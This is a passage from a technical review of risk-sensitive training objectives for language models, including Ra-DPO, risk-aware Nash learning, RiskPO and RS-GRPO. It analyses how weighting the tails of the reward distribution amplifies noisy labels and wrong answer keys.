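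None of these experiments varied the accuracy of the rewards. The same models supplied the training rewards and the main scores, so a harmful response that the scoring model missed would count as safe in both. As a partial check, the researchers used a separate language model, Gemma 4 31B, to compare the policies. The conditioned policy again did about as well as the separately trained ones, which won 49 to 56% of the comparisons.

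### Limiting drift token by token

Risk-aware DPO (Ra-DPO) addresses the risk that training damages abilities the model already had. In *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that penalising only the average drift from the reference model is too weak.

A nested risk measure adjusts for risk at every step of a sequence, while a static one adjusts once, on the total. Suppose two fair coin tosses each give a reward of 0 or 1. The possible totals are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the CVaR of the total at the 50% level is 0.5. Taking the CVaR at each toss instead gives 0 both times, which adds up to 0. Nested measures are more conservative, and the gap can widen as the sequence gets longer.

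Ra-DPO adds a correction $\delta$ to DPO's margin $m$:

$$-\log\sigma(m-\delta), \qquad \delta = \beta\big(D(y_r) - D(y_c)\big)$$

$D(y)$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy over a response $y$. At each position, the method computes the log-ratio $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$ for every possible next token and summarises these values with a risk measure, such as CVaR or the entropic measure. It then sums the results over all positions. If the risk measure were the plain mean, $D$ would be a sum of KL divergences, as in the earlier method TDPO.

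Minimising this loss reduces drift along the rejected response but also rewards drift along the chosen one, because $D(y_c)$ enters with the opposite sign. A second version, Ra-DPO2, removes that reward by treating $D(y_c)$ as a constant.

Neither version detects flipped labels. A flipped label swaps the chosen and rejected responses, which reverses the signs of both $m$ and $\delta$. Ra-DPO2 then penalizes drift along the better response but not along the worse one. The correction may limit how much a flipped label damages the rest of the model, but Gao and colleagues found that strengthening DPO's ordinary KL penalty gave little protection from label noise.

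Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on film reviews and two Pythia models on the Anthropic dialogue data. Their policies mostly ranked response pairs at least as accurately as TDPO's, and drifted less from the reference model. They also report win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.1% | 44.7% |
| TDPO1 | 51.9% | 53.0% |
| TDPO2 | 52.2% | 52.2% |
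| Ra-DPO1 | 53.5% | 53.9% |
| Ra-DPO2 | 52.1% | 55.7% |

The reported uncertainty on the plain win rates is about 1.8 points, so the differences in that column are too small to distinguish from noise. The length-controlled gain over TDPO is clearer. The paper gives a GPT-4 model as the opponent, but small Pythia models are unlikely to beat GPT-4 half the time. A more plausible opponent is the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model that the paper also mentions in connection with these win rates.

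The Anthropic data contains wrong labels, but these comparisons don't vary the error rate. Zhang and colleagues list conflicting human preferences as a separate source of risk and say their method addresses only the risk from training on averages.

### Caution about the opponent

A reward model gives each response one score, which can't represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Nash learning from human feedback replaces the score with a game between two policies, in which a policy's payoff is the probability that a judge prefers its response. The solution is a policy that no other policy can beat on average, apart from the effect of the KL penalty.

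In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) replace the average payoff with a risk measure. In the version they study most closely, the uncertainty comes from the opponent's response. Suppose response A beats every opposing response with 60% probability. Response B beats four fifths of them with 75% probability and the rest with 10% probability, for an average of 62%. Training on the average slightly favors B. Training on CVaR at 20%, which averages over only the worst fifth of opposing responses for each candidate, strongly favors A because A scores 60% and B scores 10%.

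The two players' payoffs in such games ordinarily add up to one, so a developer can train a single policy against itself. If the developer applies a nonlinear risk measure to each player's payoff, the resulting values no longer add up to a constant. For example, if the payoff $X$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, CVaR at 50% is 0 for $X$ and −1 for $-X$, although $X$ and $-X$ always sum to zero. Horwitz and colleagues prove that training a policy against itself still works for measures where adding a constant to the payoff adds the same constant to the value, as with CVaR and the entropic measure. Their convergence result also requires a KL penalty strong enough to outweigh the risk measure's distortion.

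Estimates of a risk measure from a few samples are biased, and longer training doesn't remove the bias. One method keeps a running estimate of the bias and subtracts it from each update. In a simulated game with 15 samples per step and the entropic risk measure, this reduced the remaining squared error by a factor of about 50.

They report no statistically significant drop in preference win rates and consistent gains in safety, including on categories of harm left out of training. These results show robustness across different kinds of prompts, which doesn't imply robustness to wrong labels.

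The framework can also apply a risk measure across annotators, which separates a response that everyone finds acceptable from one that some people love and others hate, even if their average ratings are equal. But it can't tell a mistaken rating from a real minority view.

### Two routes to hard questions

When training models for reasoning, researchers worry that the policy settles too early on the answers it already produces most often. GRPO often quickly reduces the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible responses. Ren and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both blame the mean objective, but Ren and colleagues recommend caution, while Jiang and colleagues recommend risk-seeking.

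RiskPO applies its risk measure to bundles of questions. It takes one response to each of five questions and adds up the rewards, so a bundle scores between 0 and 5. The method tracks two quantiles of these scores during training, at 20% and 80% in the main setting. It gives extra weight to bundles below the lower quantile and stops rewarding improvement above the upper one.

Suppose the quantiles are 2 and 4, and each point below the lower quantile counts double. Bundles with scores of 0 to 5 then get advantages of −6, −4, −2, −1, 0 and 0. One more right answer raises the advantage by 2 in a bundle that scores 0 or 1, by 1 in a bundle that scores 2 or 3, and not at all in a bundle that scores 4. All five responses in a bundle share its advantage.

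RiskPO needs bundling because the reward for a single question can only be 0 or 1. When the overall failure rate is between 20% and 80%, the two quantiles are 0 and 1, so RiskPO's advantage is the reward minus one. This gives the same expected update as the mean objective. In the experiments, a bundle size of one averaged 65.80% on two easier maths tests, compared with 66.55% for GRPO and 68.25% for bundles of five. The study didn't test GRPO with bundles, so it doesn't separate the effect of bundling from the effect of risk aversion.

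On six harder maths tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 46.65% when trained with RiskPO, compared with 43.87% with DAPO and 40.41% with GRPO. Two of the six tests are AIME exams, where RiskPO's lead over DAPO amounts to three problems. Those problems account for 60% of its lead over DAPO in the six-test average.

To a first approximation, an update lowers entropy when responses that are already likely get higher advantages. RiskPO should weaken this link between likelihood and advantage because it gives no extra credit for high scores. The proof assumes that the policy is most confident at both ends of the reward distribution. Ren and colleagues checked this assumption by comparing different questions, although the theorem concerns responses to a single prompt.

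They also trained a risk-seeking version, which favoured the best bundles. It was ahead on the MATH benchmark for the first 50 steps, but then improved only from 52% to 54%, while the cautious version went from 52% to 56%. The risk-seeking version's entropy also fell sharply. They conclude that caution is better than risk-seeking.

The risk-seeking version of GRPO (RS-GRPO) applies the entropic objective to the responses to one prompt. An example with three possible responses shows why this might help. The policy gives an excellent response 1% of the time, an acceptable one 79% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, with rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. The average reward is 0.484, so the acceptable response is also above average. Because the policy samples it so often, an ordinary gradient step makes it more likely and the excellent response less likely. With the entropic objective at $\kappa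 = 8$, the acceptable response has a slightly negative advantage, and the excellent one becomes more likely.

Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 100 actions. Policies with $\kappa$ below 4 stayed at a reward of 0.6, while those with $\kappa$ of 4 or more reached the best reward of 1. They then trained language models on maths, mostly with $\kappa = 2$. The table gives the average share of problems solved over six tests, first in a single attempt and then at least once in 32 attempts.

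| Model | GRPO, 1 attempt | RS-GRPO, 1 attempt | GRPO, 32 attempts | RS-GRPO, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 21.4% | 21.3% | 37.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 26.6% | 28.6% | 45.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.7% | 30.3% | 48.1% | 53.1% |

The gain is larger with 32 attempts, but this helps a user only if something can pick out the right answer. On five of the tests, 8% of the problems that GRPO never solved became solvable, while 3% went the other way. Reliability fell slightly, as 3% of the problems that GRPO always solved were solved less reliably, while 1% moved in the opposite direction. Larger values of $\kappa$ slowed the growth of the training reward, which is consistent with the smaller weights at $\kappa = 8$ in the first table.

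RiskPO favours caution and RS-GRPO favours risk-seeking, but both methods give hard questions more weight. RiskPO does this by emphasising the lower tail, which consists of bundles that the policy finds hard. RS-GRPO emphasises the upper tail, which consists of rare successes on a prompt. The risk-seeking version that failed in RiskPO rewarded strong bundles, which come mostly from easy questions. Both sets of results therefore support giving hard questions more weight in training, but neither shows whether a policy should be cautious about its own responses.

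Both main comparisons checked answers with rules and added no wrong rewards. The extra emphasis on hard questions helps if the policy fails them because they are hard, but a question can also look hard because its answer key is wrong.

### How tail weighting magnifies noise

Suppose every judge likes a response, but 10% of the ratings flip from 1 to 0. The mean falls to 0.9, while the average of the worst 20% of ratings falls to 0.5, because half of those ratings are now errors. In general, a flip rate of $\eta$ lowers the mean by $\eta$ and the average of the worst share $\alpha$ by $\eta/\alpha$, until that average reaches zero. Likewise, if everyone dislikes a response and 10% of the ratings flip from 0 to 1, the average of the best 20% rises to 0.5.

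Training on the worst 20% of judges' scores can change which response a policy prefers if judges make more mistakes about one response than the other. Suppose one response has a mean score of 0.9, but mistaken judges pull the average of its lowest 20% of scores below 0.6. Every judge gives a second, bland response 0.6 without error. The first response has the higher mean, but a policy trained on the worst 20% prefers the bland one.

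The effect on a single update is similar. Suppose a verifier misjudges one answer in a group of eight. The table shows that answer's advantage, computed without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Group of eight answers | Mean | Entropic, κ = 2 | Entropic, κ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong, one accepted | 0.88 | 1.55 | 0.42 |
| All right, one rejected | −0.88 | −0.42 | −1.55 |

A risk-seeking update gives false successes almost twice their usual weight and halves the weight of false failures. A cautious update does the reverse. The damage comes from spending more of the training on prompts where errors make up a larger share of the tail. As in GRPO, moderate random flips don't reverse the average update on a prompt.

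With graded rewards, noise can also change the direction. If a response's score has a mean of $\mu$ and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $s$, the entropic value of always giving that response is

$$\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa s^2$$

A risk-seeking policy therefore gets a bonus for responses that the reward model scores erratically, and a risk-averse policy gets a penalty. At $\kappa = 2$, a response with a mean of 0.3 and an error of 0.6 is valued at 0.66, more than a response that reliably scores 0.5. In the three-reply example, the rare reward of 1 might be a scoring error for a reply that deserves 0. Risk-seeking training would make that reply more common for the same reason that it would promote a reply that deserved the 1.

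Wrong answer keys are especially harmful to methods that favour hard questions, because a question with a wrong key appears unsolved. Suppose 10% of prompts have a wrong key, and the policy's answers match the key 5% of the time on those prompts and 75% of the time on the rest. Measured by the total size of the advantages, the prompts with wrong keys supply 2.7% of the update under the mean objective, 11% at $\kappa = 2$ and 1% at $\kappa = -2$. The update on these prompts reinforces the mistake in the key, so quadrupling their share at $\kappa = 2$ does more harm than extra random variation would.

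RiskPO has a related problem with wrong answer keys. A question with a wrong key lowers the score of nearly every bundle that includes it, so more of those bundles fall into the tail, which gets extra weight. The other four responses in each bundle then share an advantage distorted by the wrong key.

A developer who knew which error was more common could choose the tail accordingly, using a risk-seeking objective if it was false failures and a cautious one if it was false successes. But overall error rates can mislead on prompts that the policy rarely solves, which a risk-seeking objective weights most. Although most of the errors that El Mansouri and colleagues measured in the AceMath reward model were false failures, which seems to favour risk-seeking, the same error rates would make 62% of accepted answers wrong on a prompt that the policy solves 2% of the time.
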